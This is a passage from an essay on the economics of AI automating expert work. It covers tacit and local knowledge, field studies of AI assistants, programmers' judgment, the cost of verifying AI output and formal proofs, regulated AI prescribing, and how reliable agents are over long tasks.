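A machine's tacit knowledge is also much easier to copy than a person's. An apprentice needs years to acquire what a retiring electrician knows, but a company can copy a trained model in minutes, with everything it has learned, even though nobody can put that knowledge into words either. The TEA laser spread slowly because the knowledge of how to build it travelled with people. Storing tacit knowledge in a file removes much of the reason it was scarce.

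To learn a task from examples, a system needs recordings of people doing it or a way to practise it, as well as some way to tell good results from bad. In *Some Simple Economics of AGI*, Catalini, Hui and Wu (2026) accordingly argue that the boundary of automation, which used to run between routine and non-routine tasks, now runs between tasks whose results people can measure and tasks whose results they cannot.

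### Customer-support agents

The best-known early evidence that a language model could pass on unwritten skill comes from customer support. Erik Brynjolfsson, Danielle Li and Lindsey Raymond studied a company whose agents gave technical help to business customers by text chat. The company introduced an assistant, built on one of OpenAI's GPT models, that suggested replies during the conversation. Agents received it at different times, so the researchers could compare those who had it with those still waiting for it.

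Their 2023 draft covered 5,179 agents. Agents using the assistant resolved 14 per cent more issues an hour on average, a figure *An Automated Survey of Generative Artificial Intelligence* (2023) also reports. Novice and low-skilled agents improved by 34 per cent, while the most experienced and skilled gained little or nothing. Customers were in a better mood, and fewer agents left their jobs.

The researchers also compared the text of the chats and found, according to the literature review *Empowering Business Transformation* (2023), that the assistant led weaker agents to write more like strong ones. The natural interpretation is that the model learned the best agents' habits from old conversations and passed them on to the others. This would also explain why the best agents benefited so little, since the suggestions contained what they already did. Another possible explanation is that a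 language model writes clear, polite prose whatever the company's records contain, and that alone might bring a weak agent's chats closer to a strong one's.

*Generative AI in Action* (2026), a later field experiment at the Chinese company Alibaba, found that AI help let support agents identify problems faster and finish chats sooner, and that customers gave higher ratings. It found no drop in the number of customers who returned with the same problem, so the faster answers were not clearly better at solving it. It also found signs that the suggestions disrupted top performers' work.

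The assistant in the American study used an early model and left every reply to a human agent, so the study cannot show how current systems perform when they handle the whole conversation. It does show that the company's chat logs contained some of the knowledge that separated good agents from poor ones, and that software could extract enough of it to be useful. Good agents had gained this knowledge over years on the job, and no training manual had managed to convey it.

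### Explaining experts

The assistant never described what the good agents were doing. *Large Language Models Can Explain Experts Better Than Experts Themselves* (Cho, Funk and colleagues, 2026) tested whether a model could put such knowledge into words. The study used excerpts from online mathematics lessons for children in the first to fifth grades. Each excerpt ended with a pupil's mistake and came with one reply from a novice tutor and another from an expert.

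Other researchers had interviewed four expert tutors and drawn up a three-step account of how they decide what to say. Cho and colleagues gave 320 of the excerpts to GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024, and asked it to work out the experts' thinking from them. It produced a guide of about eight steps. The team then tested both sets of advice, first on GPT-4o and then on people.

GPT-4o replied to 122 mistakes that were not among its examples and scored the replies from 0 to 10 for usefulness, caring and sounding human. Its replies averaged 0.25 points higher with its own guide than with the experts' account, and 0.72 points higher than with no guidance. In the second test, 456 people with no experience of teaching mathematics each replied to five mistakes, and only usefulness and caring counted.

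| Guidance given to the novices | Average score compared with the experts' replies |
|---|---|
| None | 0.84 lower |
| The experts' own account | 0.43 lower |
| GPT-4o's guide, drawn from the lessons | 0.09 higher |

The difference of about half a point out of ten between the two kinds of guidance is statistically significant, but the novices' slight lead over the experts is not.

About four-fifths of that half-point came from caring. The guides did not clearly differ in usefulness. Under GPT-4o's guide, the tutor should begin by acknowledging the pupil's effort and end with encouragement, and about 60 per cent of the replies from novices who read it opened with something like "Great job" or "Good try". Under the experts' guide, the tutor should classify the error, choose from a list of strategies and identify the intention behind the choice. This is a reasonable way to analyse a decision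 but a poor set of instructions for a beginner. Part of the difference Cho and colleagues measured may therefore come from comparing an analysis with a checklist.

When GPT-4o wrote its replies using general teaching tips from two American colleges, its overall scores were statistically indistinguishable from those it achieved with its own guide. But its own guide led by 0.4 and 0.6 points on usefulness, which suggests that GPT-4o had learned something specifically about correcting mathematical mistakes. It needed a reasonable number of lessons to do so. With only one to three, its results were unstable and near or below those of the experts.

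A language model, GPT-4o, gave all these scores. Eight people with tutoring experience rated a sample, and their rankings agreed fairly well with GPT-4o's overall (a correlation of 0.71) but less well on usefulness (0.54). A different company's model gave similar scores. Two newer models largely reproduced the results when they did the whole exercise, but a weaker one failed. No child took part, so the results don't show whether the replies would help pupils learn.

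Cho and colleagues think the result confirms Polanyi, because advice drawn from what the experts did worked better than advice drawn from what they said. Yet any teacher could have said "acknowledge the student's effort". This was relational knowledge in Collins's sense, which the experts had left out or buried in a list, and the model identified it as important. That is useful, and much cheaper than interviewing experts, but it does not show that a model can state knowledge that people cannot put into words.

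A machine doesn't have to explain a task to automate it. Even without guidance, GPT-4o's own replies scored within 0.04 points of the experts', though GPT-4o also did the scoring.

### Skills that leave no record

The strongest objection is that both studies took place in text chats, which capture the expert's entire performance, while a plumber's work is largely physical. Nobody has recorded how hard experienced plumbers turn a corroded nut before they stop and reach for the heat gun, and a video would not capture the force. In *AI's Use of Knowledge in Society*, Brynjolfsson and Hitzig wrote in September 2025 that people still folded laundry and buttoned shirts more reliably than machines. Yet Cheng points out that robots made their real advances in handling objects once engineers stopped programming them with rules and let them learn by imitation and by trial and error. Bodily skill therefore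 no longer has to be written down before it can be automated. It still seems hard to automate because examples are scarce and the hardware is difficult, and both of those can change.

A model cannot learn local knowledge from examples elsewhere. Only the man who rewired a house in 1987 may know that he ran a cable diagonally behind the kitchen wall. Much office knowledge is also local, such as which customer always pays late or why a programmer left a strange-looking line of code alone. Economists call information sticky when it is difficult or expensive to move from the place where a problem arises. A capable system can find some of it by reading files or asking people, but only if it has access and somebody remembers.

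Rare cases, such as Autor's unfamiliar fuse box, are a related difficulty. Brynjolfsson and Hitzig note that systems trained on past data handle common situations well but can fail on unusual ones with few or no examples, and that people often need fewer examples to learn. They expect humans to keep an advantage, but in increasingly unusual cases.

Collins's pessimism about whether machines can acquire collective knowledge looks less secure than it did in 2010. Language models have learned a great deal from text about how people speak to one another and what counts as rude or reassuring. But conventions keep changing after the text is written, and some are never written down. For example, a new employee learns within weeks which office rules everyone ignores.

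These replies apply far better to some workers than to others, and better to plumbers than to the people the analogy is meant to reassure, such as programmers. Programmers work in text, and public archives hold vast amounts of their code, along with corrections, discussions of what was wrong, and tests that show whether a program runs. Few occupations have left such a complete record of skilled practice, or one with such clear signs of success and failure. If electricians stayed in work because of their tacit knowledge, programmers have less of that protection than almost anyone, though they may have others.

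### Who decides once local knowledge can travel

Brynjolfsson and Hitzig explain how copying an expert's knowledge can reduce her authority as well as her pay. They start from Friedrich Hayek, who argued in 1945 that no central planner could run an economy well because so much of the relevant knowledge is local, fleeting or tacit. He concluded that decisions should stay with the person on the spot. If AI can collect that knowledge and send it elsewhere, the argument for leaving the expert in charge is weaker.

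Their model has a headquarters and two local managers, who might run two cafés in a chain. Each café needs equipment, such as ovens, and knowledge of local tastes, and neither is useful without the other. No contract can cover everything that may happen, so how hard each party works depends on what it could earn if negotiations broke down. As long as the knowledge stays in a manager's head, the chain does best if she owns her café's ovens. She could then earn more if negotiations broke down, so she puts more effort into learning what her customers like, while headquarters' incentives stay the same.

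Once AI makes the knowledge transferable, headquarters can own both the ovens and the knowledge and run the cafés together. Central ownership is then certain to produce more if

λ > 1 + 3α

Here λ is the factor by which joint direction multiplies the value of a little extra effort, and α is the share of that value a manager could achieve without headquarters. If she could achieve a fifth of it alone, λ must exceed 1.6 to justify taking the decisions away from her. That is easier to justify when she can achieve less alone.

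A headquarters may still be unable to keep track of everything. For N cafés, of which headquarters can follow only K, and with managers who are all alike, the condition becomes

λ > (N/K) × (1 + α(N + 1)/(N − 1))

With ten cafés and α still one fifth, λ must exceed about 2.5 if headquarters can follow five of them, but only about 1.24 if it can follow all ten. AI therefore favours headquarters both by moving the knowledge there and by helping headquarters process it.

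Most of the evidence they offer predates generative AI. In the 1980s the biscuit chain Mrs. Fields used a central computer system to tell its shops when to mix dough, what to bake and when to hand out samples. Its co-founder said, "The manager's responsibility is to execute the plan – not to plan". Walmart took similar control of what its shops stocked. The four largest firms' share of American retailing rose from under 15 per cent in the 1970s to over 40 per cent. That rise fits the theory but is a weak test of it, since many things helped big chains grow. The biscuit system worked from explicit instructions, which suggests that much of what the shop managers knew had never been tacit.

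Goldfarb, in *Artificial intelligence and decentralization*, replies that knowledge could just as well flow the other way. In a franchise, the manual often already covers the local work, while the tacit skill in marketing and supply chains is at headquarters. An independent restaurant with a capable AI could forecast demand and manage its stock as well as a chain. Brynjolfsson and Hitzig accept that this can happen, but think the gains from coordination will usually outweigh it.

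Which of them is right probably depends on who owns the records and who can use the resulting model. The support company owned its agents' chats, so it could turn the best agents' habits into a tool. Nobody else has a similar record of a self-employed electrician's work, so he might gain from other people's knowledge without giving up his own. That could change if he started wearing a camera at work to get a discount on his insurance.

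Experts may also hand over their knowledge willingly. Catalini and colleagues describe a "Codifier's Curse", in which senior professionals each have good reason to sell what they know as training data, even though together they are training their replacements. A specialist who refuses gains little if her colleagues sell. Brynjolfsson and Hitzig add that people have less reason to acquire skills if someone else will own the results.

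If people learn less because they rely on AI, AI systems could eventually run short of human examples to learn from. Stone Center's *AI and Collective Knowledge* (2026) summarises a model by Daron Acemoglu, Dingwen Kong and Asuman Ozdaglar in which people who learn for their own purposes also add to the general stock of knowledge. When AI agents make that effort unnecessary, people learn less and the stock shrinks. In the extreme case, little useful general knowledge remains. This result is theoretical, not an observed trend, and it assumes that AI does not replenish the stock itself. A system that can practise a task and check its own results, as in much programming, may not need new human examples.

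## Understanding the problem and judging the result

A homeowner with weak water pressure may need a new valve, a new pipe, or to talk to the neighbour who shares her supply. Somebody has to find out which, and a plumber who is excellent at fitting valves may be poor at working out whether a house needs one. Somebody also has to decide afterwards whether the repair solved the problem. Narayanan and Kapoor describe knowledge work as a sandwich in which AI takes over only the middle. Their description depends on machines remaining worse than people at both understanding the problem and judging the result.

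### Knowledge of a particular place

Hayek's 1945 essay *The Use of Knowledge in Society* describes people who earn their living almost entirely from local knowledge. A shipper makes money by filling steamers that would otherwise sail empty or half full, and an estate agent knows of opportunities that will soon be gone. Unlike the tacit skill that interested Polanyi, most of this knowledge is easy to put into words. The shipper could tell a rival in one sentence which ship has room this week, and he profits because the rival doesn't know.

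Hayek thought prices spare people from learning most such facts. When tin becomes scarce, its price rises, and manufacturers use less of it without knowing what has happened at the mines. But a programmer cannot learn from a price what a payroll clerk needs her software to do. He has to ask her, and she may not know which parts of her job are worth mentioning.

The term sticky information comes from Eric von Hippel, who studies innovation at MIT. In 1994 he argued that people tend to solve a problem wherever the stickiest information is. If the customer and the designer both hold sticky information, the work goes back and forth between them.

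A year later he and Marcie Tyre described a machine that placed components on circuit boards, using a camera to find metal patterns on each board. It worked in the laboratory but sometimes failed in the factory, because some boards there were light yellow and the camera could not pick out the metal against them. The factory staff had always known their boards varied in colour, but had never mentioned it because they did not know the designers would care, and the samples they had sent happened to be green.

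Von Hippel later described a way around this problem. Makers of custom chips found it hard to learn exactly what each customer wanted, so they gave customers software to design their own circuits. This worked because general skill in chip design was easier to transfer than customers' knowledge of their own products. A coding agent similarly brings much of a developer's skill to the dispatcher or accountant who has the problem. That is good for people with local knowledge, but not obviously good for developers.

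Invoices are a good example of sticky information in an office, according to *Depth Over Breadth* (2026), an essay by a computer scientist who worked on accounting software. A general AI model can read the supplier's name, the date and the total from the page. But the invoice almost never shows the account to charge or the code for the property, because the supplier does not know how its customer keeps its books. The explanation for a coding decision may be in an old email, and two clerks may code similar invoices differently.

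The essay recommends letting AI process routine invoices and send uncertain ones to an accountant, whose corrections then train the system. It concludes that the accountant is the engine of the system and will not be replaced. But each correction transfers a little of her knowledge to the software. The essay concedes that AI could in theory absorb everything she knows, but predicts that new problems and regulations will keep her ahead. That depends on whether the business changes faster than the system learns, and in many accounts departments it probably does not.

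### What a programmer has to understand

Software developers have long argued that typing code is the easy part of their job. Fred Brooks, who had managed the development of IBM's OS/360 operating system, made the best-known version of this argument in *No Silver Bullet* (1986). He distinguished the essential difficulty of software, which is working out the data, rules and relationships that a program must contain, from the accidental difficulty of expressing them in a form that a computer can run.

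Brooks predicted that no single invention would make programmers ten times as productive within a decade. If accidental work takes up a share *a* of the total effort, removing all of it multiplies productivity by

1 / (1 − a)

If half the work were accidental, a perfect code generator would therefore only double productivity. A tenfold gain would require at least nine-tenths of the work to be accidental, and Brooks thought earlier inventions such as high-level programming languages had already brought the share well below that.

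Brooks thought the hardest part of building software was "deciding precisely what to build". Customers usually cannot say what they want until they have tried a version of it, so he recommended building prototypes early. When an agent can produce a working prototype in an hour, a customer can try five in a day and find out what she wants much sooner. Faster coding therefore reduces some of the essential difficulty too, and the formula, which holds that difficulty fixed, understates the gain from AI.

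The Danish computer scientist Peter Naur went further in *Programming as Theory Building* (1985). He held that the real product of programming is a theory in the programmers' heads, and that the code and its documentation record only part of it. He took this sense of "theory" from Gilbert Ryle, a philosopher known for his work on knowing how to do things. A programmer who has the theory can explain how each part of the program relates to the outside world, why it is written as it is, and how best to change it.

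Naur's main evidence came from a compiler, a program that translates code into machine instructions. One team had built it, and a second team wanted to extend it for a slightly different language. The second team had the full code, thorough documentation and the first team's advice. Even so, the second team often proposed additions that ignored what the design already made possible and would have spoiled it. The original programmers spotted these mistakes at once and suggested simple changes that fitted the design. Years later, after other programmers had taken over without the original team's guidance, Naur found that the original structure was still visible but that later additions had made it useless.

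Naur concluded that a program dies when the team that holds its theory breaks up, even if the code still runs. If he was right, a company whose agents write its software may own programs that are dead from the start, since no employee ever had the theory. But an agent can read a large body of code in minutes and explain it to anyone who asks, which no programmer could do in 1985. Naur would have answered that some of the reasons for a design lie in the business the code serves, and reading the code cannot recover them. His evidence was a couple of cases from his own experience, so it is hard to know how often he was right even then.

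### The dispatcher and the engineer

Aaron Brethorst's 2026 essay *Domain Expertise Has Always Been the Real Moat* applies a similar view to AI agents. He writes that code was always a transcription of an understanding that took much longer to acquire. Before writing a payroll system, a developer had to learn what happens when someone's pay rate changes in the middle of a pay period. With an agent, people can get the code without acquiring that understanding.

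Brethorst compares two people who use such an agent. A logistics dispatcher cannot program, but she can look at a schedule and see immediately that no driver could legally work one of the shifts. A good software engineer who knows nothing about haulage can tell whether the program is well built, but he may miss the illegal shift because the program runs and passes every test he thought to write. The engineer used to have the advantage, since he could slowly learn the dispatcher's business while she was never going to spend years learning to program. Now the agent supplies the programming. Brethorst thinks the most valuable person will have both skills, and advises engineers to learn an industry.

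His example is weaker than it looks because the eleven-hour limit on truck driving is a published American regulation, so the engineer could ask an AI system about it and write the missing test that afternoon. The dispatcher's advantage is more secure when the rule isn't written down, for instance if she knows that drivers always wait two hours at one customer's warehouse.

She can also be wrong about things she cannot see. One developer, commenting online, described an app that a founder had built with AI. The founder knew his field but had no software experience. For each item on a menu, the database had separate yes-or-no entries for ingredients such as milk, coffee and sugar. The app worked and looked right on screen. But when a new item contained an ingredient he had not foreseen, recording it meant changing the database and the code that relied on it. A simple list of ingredients would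 have avoided this. By then the app was so hard to extend that the founder was looking for a developer.

This is one anecdote from a developer, and it makes developers look good. A better model might also have chosen the list unprompted. But the anecdote does show that knowing the domain is different from knowing how to build software. The dispatcher can see mistakes about the domain as soon as she reads the schedule. Mistakes in how the program is built may stay hidden until somebody wants to change it, so people who build software without a developer tend to learn late that they needed one.

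Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026) tests Brethorst's claim on a much larger scale. It covers about 400,000 sessions with the company's coding agent, Claude Code, between October 2025 and April 2026. An AI model read the transcripts and rated each user's expertise in the task. An accountant who had never used Python could count as an expert if she specified exactly which reconciliation rules a script had to follow.

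Anthropic found that novices reached verified success in 15 per cent of sessions, compared with 28 to 33 per cent for users rated intermediate or higher. Verified success required hard evidence, such as passing tests. These figures are adjusted for the type and estimated value of the work, the month, the subject and whether the user worked in software. When sessions ran into trouble, experts rescued 15 per cent of theirs and novices 4 per cent. Occupation mattered less. In sessions that produced code, people in software jobs reached verified success 34 per cent of the time and everyone else 29 per cent.

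These figures support Brethorst's view that understanding the task matters more than a background in coding. They give less support to his emphasis on ten years of experience, because most of the improvement came between novice and intermediate. The ratings may also be partly circular, because the model judged expertise by how precisely users gave instructions and by who corrected whom, and a session that is going well may make its user look more expert. Anthropic also did not observe what happened to the software afterwards. The menu app would probably have counted as a success, so the study cannot show how much the developer's knowledge of construction is worth.

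That knowledge may be getting easier to acquire. *Programming experience is no longer a moat* (2026), written by someone who has programmed for more than 15 years, agrees that an experienced programmer can see "the maintenance bill" behind code that works. But it argues that AI helps beginners become competent faster, because they can get an error explained in seconds and ask for several solutions to compare. As with Autor's air traffic controllers, judgment could remain essential to software and still pay less if many more people acquire enough of it.

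### When checking becomes the bottleneck

*Some Simple Economics of AGI*, by Catalini and colleagues, builds a theory of the whole economy around judgment. It compares the cost of automating a task with the cost of verifying that the result is correct and fit for its purpose. The cost of automating falls quickly as computing power and accumulated data grow, but the cost of verifying falls slowly because it depends on human time and experience, and on how long the consequences of a mistake take to appear.

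Suppose an engineer needs ten hours to write a component and two to check it, so she finishes one every twelve hours. If an agent reduces the writing time to zero, she can finish one every two hours, six times as many. Her output cannot rise further until checking gets faster too. Brooks's formula applies here again, with checking as the part that remains.

She could also skip the checking. Catalini and colleagues sort tasks by whether they are cheap to automate and whether people can afford to verify them:

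| | Affordable to verify | Too costly to verify |
|---|---|---|
| **Cheap to automate** | Safe Industrial Zone | Runaway Risk Zone |
| **Hard to automate** | Human Artisan Zone | Pure Tacit Zone |

They think early uses of generative AI, such as chat, images and short pieces of code, caught on because people could check the results in seconds. Longer and riskier tasks tend to fall in the Runaway Risk Zone. A company that uses unchecked work there keeps the savings, while customers and the public bear part of the cost of mistakes, so competition encourages companies to check too little. So even if only people can verify the work, there is no guarantee that anyone will pay them to do it.

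In the search for software security flaws, checking has fallen behind detection. In May 2026 Anthropic reported that its model Claude Mythos Preview had flagged 23,019 possible vulnerabilities in open-source software, and estimated that 6,202 were of high or critical severity. Security firms, and in a few cases Anthropic itself, had carefully assessed 1,752 of those 6,202, or 28 per cent. *Anthropic's Claude Mythos Flags 23K Potential Open-Source Security Flaws* (Ticong, 2026) reports that Anthropic described verification, disclosure and patching as the new bottleneck.

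The assessors found that 90.6 per cent of the flaws they examined were real, but confirmed only 62.4 per cent as high or critical severity. The model was much better at finding flaws than at ranking their severity, and people with limited time for repairs need to know which flaws are most serious. But with nine in ten reports correct, a project's maintainers could reasonably start fixing some bugs without waiting for an outside assessment. Better work needs less checking, so the size of the bottleneck depends on the quality of what AI produces as well as the amount.

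Catalini and colleagues warn that using AI to check AI's work creates false confidence, because models with similar training are likely to miss the same errors. The danger is real when one model assesses another's work without testing it. It is smaller when the checker runs the program or compares its output with known answers, because the result then depends on more than the models' judgment.

Ajay Agrawal and his co-authors draw a related distinction in a 2025 model that Catalini and colleagues summarise. In it, AI substitutes for the effort and skill of implementation but complements "opportunity judgment", their term for the ability to see where an improvement is possible. Someone who notices ten possible improvements a week gains little if each takes a month to carry out, and a great deal if each takes an hour. Catalini and colleagues object that in the model only people have this judgment,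 whereas agents that plan and learn will increasingly acquire it.

### Whether judgment stays human

Researchers have begun to test that objection on AI research, where judgment is called taste. In *TasteVal*, Jaffe and Sherburn (2026) measured how well AI models choose experiments. They set eight open-ended machine learning problems, such as selecting training data for a language model. The tested model described an experiment in words, a separate coding agent ran it and reported the result, and the model then chose what to try next. The tested model wrote none of the experimental code, so programming skill could not directly raise its score.

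The human baseline came from 24 people with relevant research experience, who had recently worked at organisations such as OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Oxford. They worked through the same coding agent, with the same limit of 40 hours on one powerful chip. At least two attempted each problem, and Jaffe and Sherburn kept the best attempt. They compared people and models by a ratio:

compute multiplier = chip hours the expert needs to reach a score ÷ chip hours the model needs to reach it

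The model and the expert rarely finished with the same score, so the comparison uses the lower of their final scores. Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 had a multiplier of 2.3 (95 per cent confidence interval 1.15 to 4.37), meaning it needed less than half the experts' computing time. An attempt by Opus 5.5 cost an average of $282, compared with $9,123 for an expert. Among the leading models, the multiplier had doubled about every three months since December 2025.

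It is therefore no longer plausible that only people can choose what to try next. But the tasks left out much of what Brethorst means by judgment. Jaffe and Sherburn chose the problems, and the model received a score after each attempt. Brethorst's engineer gets no score, and the dispatcher is valuable because she can provide that feedback.

Jaffe and Sherburn also removed the scoring method from four of the tasks and told the model only that a hidden score existed. The multiplier of Claude Opus 5.0, an earlier model, dropped from 1.12 to 0.54, and that of the older Opus 4.5 from 0.14 to 0.057. With so few tasks, neither drop was statistically significant. The experts never attempted this version, so their performance might have dropped as much. Both models nearly always built their own tests, but Opus 4.5's often predicted the hidden score poorly.

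People kept an advantage in interpreting results. In the transcripts that Jaffe and Sherburn reviewed, the best experts first measured how much the score varied when they repeated the same experiment, and later ignored any improvement smaller than that. Claude Fable 5.1, another leading model, rarely repeated an experiment to check whether a gain was luck. None of the 540 AI solutions that Jaffe and Sherburn classified contained a truly new component, but neither did the experts' solutions, so this is little evidence about human originality.

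Models have done worse at choosing worthwhile problems. Zhong, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *IdeaTaste*, gave six models the literature of four research fields up to the end of 2025 and had them write more than 90,000 research proposals. They then compared the proposals with papers that people in those fields published in 2026. The proposals resembled those papers about 18 per cent as closely as the papers resembled one another. The models often picked the same problems as people, but seldom the same approach.

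A proposal that nobody pursued might still be a good one, so expert reviewers also compared proposals and papers without knowing which were which. The AI proposals fell furthest behind the papers on likelihood of success, and the proposals that resembled no human paper did worst. The models included small, cheap ones such as Claude Haiku 4.5 and Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite, so the result is a poor guide to the best systems. It may also soon be out of date, since scores in TasteVal rose quickly.

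### Proofs and what they leave open

Mathematical proof is the most reliable way to make checking easy. Ordinary tests show that a program behaves correctly on the inputs tried, while formal verification proves that it has a certain property for every input the proof covers. A small, trusted program checks each step of the proof. Formal verification used to take experts many years, so few companies tried it.

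Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (2026) describes a project with the company Theorem in which Claude proved security properties of 123 open-source libraries, which are collections of code that other programs reuse. The project started with the libraries' fuzz tests, which feed a program large numbers of odd inputs to see whether it crashes. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Details Claude's No-Crash Proofs for 239 Fuzz-Test Entry Points* (2026) reports that Claude turned 239 of these tests into proofs in a few weeks. Each proof shows that the test program will not crash, misuse memory or fail one of its built-in checks on any input under 64 megabytes. Claude also patched bugs it found along the way.

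The guarantee covers a simplified computer with one type of processor and a fixed amount of memory. It does not cover parts of a library that the tests never reach, and it does not rule out other kinds of bug. For example, a sales tax library could have such a proof and still apply the wrong rate.

Tolmach and Klaus (2026) explain in *The proof is in the spec* that even after a proof has been checked, someone must still establish that the mathematical model matches the real program, and that the specification, the formal statement of what the program should do, matches what people want. They work for a company that sells verification, so they have a commercial interest in this work being difficult, but their examples are persuasive.

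In one case, researchers gave an AI tool a false statement to translate into formal language. The statement was that if 3^x = 5, then 3^(x+2) = 51. The correct answer is 45, since adding two to the exponent multiplies the result by nine. The tool translated the statement with x as a natural number (0, 1, 2 and so on). No natural number satisfies 3^x = 5, and in logic anything follows from an impossible assumption, so the false statement became provable. A proof checker would correctly accept the proof, because the mistake was in the translation.

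Specifications for ordinary software can fail in the same way. Suppose the dispatcher's company wants a proof that its program never schedules a driver for more than eleven hours. A program that produces an empty schedule meets this requirement. Someone has to add that every delivery needs a driver, that drivers need breaks, and that the truck has to return. Each addition requires knowledge of haulage, and the proof checker cannot detect a missing rule.

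The 123 libraries avoided most of this difficulty because almost everyone agrees that software should not crash. In *Formal Verification is Not Verifiable*, Keles (2026) argues that correctness becomes harder to define as software gets closer to its users. He compares a database to a car's engine and a user interface to the car's seat, for which there is no formula. He wants people to name the properties they have proved instead of calling software "formally verified".

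Even so, proofs can greatly reduce how much people have to read. In *AlphaProof Code*, Chaudhuri, Ferraiuolo and colleagues (2026) used a team of AI agents from Google DeepMind to prove security properties of the code behind the messaging service Signal. One agent wrote the specifications with human guidance, and others found the proofs on their own. A computer can check the resulting proofs, which total about 6.5 million lines, so people need to scrutinize only the about 26,000 lines that the proofs rely on, including the specifications and a description of how the processor behaves.

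This is a partial answer to Catalini and colleagues, who treat human attention as the limit on verification. Where people can state exactly what they want, proof greatly eases this limit. People still have the smaller but harder job of writing the specification, and AI is starting to help with that too. Anthropic's *Finding logic bugs without general-purpose bug oracles* (2026) compares four ways of using language models to find violations of the implicit rules that govern how a program should behave, and reports that the simplest worked best. A model that can infer some of these rules from the code can also help write the specification. It will have more trouble with unwritten rules that only the dispatcher knows.

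### Who answers for the result

A customer who can specify the work and check it may still prefer to pay a supplier, because somebody has to maintain the product and answer for its failures. Brooks had already described buying software instead of building it as the most radical option. A program's buyers share the cost of developing and maintaining it. If a security flaw costs $50,000 to repair, a vendor with a thousand customers needs $50 from each, while a company that wrote its own program pays the full amount. AI may make the repair cheaper for both, but the vendor can still spread the cost across its customers.

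At least one company seems to have abandoned its own software because of the maintenance. A post online in March 2026 described a start-up where the head of quality assurance, who was not a developer, had built a replacement for the company's project-tracking software. By July, according to the same second-hand account, the company had gone back to a paid product because maintaining its own took too much time. Investors who sold software shares in February 2026, fearing that customers would write their own programs, had mainly considered the cost of building them. Agents may eventually take over the maintenance too, but someone would still have to notice when it went wrong.

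Liability is a stronger reason to use a supplier, since better software does not remove it. Catalini and colleagues expect firms to earn more from insuring results as producing them becomes cheap, and to compete on their ability to absorb rare, expensive failures. Carrying that risk takes capital, a record of past results and perhaps an insurance policy, but not necessarily many experts. A supplier with ten engineers could accept liability for work that once needed a hundred, so liability protects suppliers' business better than their employees' jobs.

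Licences protect workers more directly, because they reserve certain decisions for qualified people. Doctors have this protection and most software developers don't, but a state can relax it. In October 2026 Utah began a pilot in which an AI system from Nolla Health issues new acne prescriptions without a doctor's visit (*Utah approves 1st AI pilot to issue initial prescriptions*, Becker's Hospital Review, 2026). The system can choose only from a short list of topical treatments. Utah already allowed another company's AI to renew prescriptions for nearly 200 common medicines for chronic conditions.

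Supervision of the acne system loosens in stages. A doctor approves every prescription for the first 100 patients, reviews the system's decisions after they are made until the 500th patient, and then checks only a weekly sample. The state has in effect made verification cheaper by using early results to justify less checking later.

What those results justify depends on how serious a mistake would be. If the doctors found no serious errors among the first 100 patients, the true error rate could still be as high as about 3 per cent, at 95 per cent confidence. After 500 patients without a serious error, the upper limit would be about 0.6 per cent. That may be good enough for an acne cream, but for a drug that could kill a patient, a regulator would need many more cases before letting doctors move to weekly samples.

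## The difference between information and execution

A patient in Utah can look up online which acne creams doctors prescribe, but she still needs somebody to prescribe one. Nolla's system issues the prescription. The analogy's fourth premise is that AI does to expert work what the internet did to the trades. That premise fails to the extent that AI finishes the work itself, and by late 2026 agents could finish many of the tasks people do at a computer.

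### Five steps of a job

Suppose a shop's website starts refusing some customers' bank cards. Someone has to find the cause, decide how to fix it, change the code, check that cards go through again, and put the new version live. A plumber fixing a leak goes through much the same stages of diagnosis, planning, repair, checking and handover. The tools available to the shopkeeper differ in how much of each stage they handle.

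| Step | Search engine or video | Chatbot | AI agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Diagnosis | Lists common causes | Suggests likely causes from her description | Reads the error records and tests each suspect |
| Planning | Shows how others fixed it | Writes a plan for her site | Writes a plan and changes it if it fails |
| Doing | Nothing | Writes code for her to install | Changes the code |
| Checking | Describes a working checkout | Comments on results she reports | Makes test payments |
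| Handing over | Nothing | Drafts an explanation | Puts the new version live, if she lets it |

A search engine gives her something to read, and she does all the work herself. A chatbot can respond to the particulars of her site, which Autor's video could not do for his fuse box, but she still has to install the code and come back with the next error message. An agent changes the code, checks the result and tries again without her having to relay what happened.

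The Rundown AI's *OpenAI says agents finish nearly half of tasks* (2026) mentions a case at Anthropic in which Claude diagnosed a broken pipeline, repaired it, tested the repair and then asked an engineer whether to deploy it. The engineer may have needed to know the system well to answer, but he no longer had to do the repair.

What an agent can do also depends on the access its user gives it. Without the password to the shop's server, it can only tell the user how to make changes there.

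### What each tool can save

Suppose a job costs $1,000, and a tool takes over a share *s* of the work at a fraction *c* of what that work used to cost. The job then costs

$1,000 × (1 − s + s × c)

If looking things up makes up 5 per cent of an electrician's costs and free information removes all of it, *s* is 0.05 and *c* is zero, so a $1,000 job costs $950. Better videos cannot save more than that $50. An agent that does 80 per cent of a $1,000 programming job for almost nothing cuts the cost to about $200. Free information was unlikely to ruin the trades by making tradesmen cheaper, because looking things up was such a small part of the bill.

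A homeowner who follows the video herself avoids the electrician's bill altogether, but only by supplying the labour.

The $200 figure depends on the agent being nearly free. If it costs a quarter as much as the person it replaces, the job costs $400. Heavy use of agents can be expensive. In October 2026, OpenAI's median researcher used $2,400 worth of agent work a day at list prices, and those at the 90th percentile used $23,000 worth, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents’ Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (2026). OpenAI runs its own models, so its real costs are presumably lower. Prices are also falling. Franzen's *Anthropic releases Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2* (2026) reports that the new models cost 20 per cent less than the previous version for the same amount of text.

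### Long chains of steps

An agent saves money only if it gets the job right, which is harder when the job is long. If every step must succeed, and each does so with probability *r* independently of the others, the chance of finishing *n* steps is

r^n

| Reliability of each step | 5 steps | 20 steps | 100 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| 95% | 77% | 36% | 0.6% |
| 99% | 95% | 82% | 37% |
| 99.9% | 99.5% | 98% | 90% |

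An agent that gets each step right 95 per cent of the time would do well in a short demonstration but fail nearly two-thirds of twenty-step jobs. The table also shows that an improvement of only four percentage points, to 99 per cent, would let it complete most of those jobs.

One bad step can spoil a chain of work, as an example from mathematics shows. The Rundown AI reports that OpenAI released a collection of AI-generated results on 6 October 2026 and withdrew three manuscripts the next day because a sign error had undermined one argument and the work that depended on it.

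The formula assumes that nobody corrects mistakes along the way. If an agent makes a mistake in 5 per cent of steps but catches and repairs four out of five of them, errors remain in only 1 per cent of steps, and its chance of finishing twenty steps correctly rises from 36 to 82 per cent. Correcting mistakes is easier in programming, where a crash reveals them at once, than in designing a logo.

### Why the remaining steps can gain value

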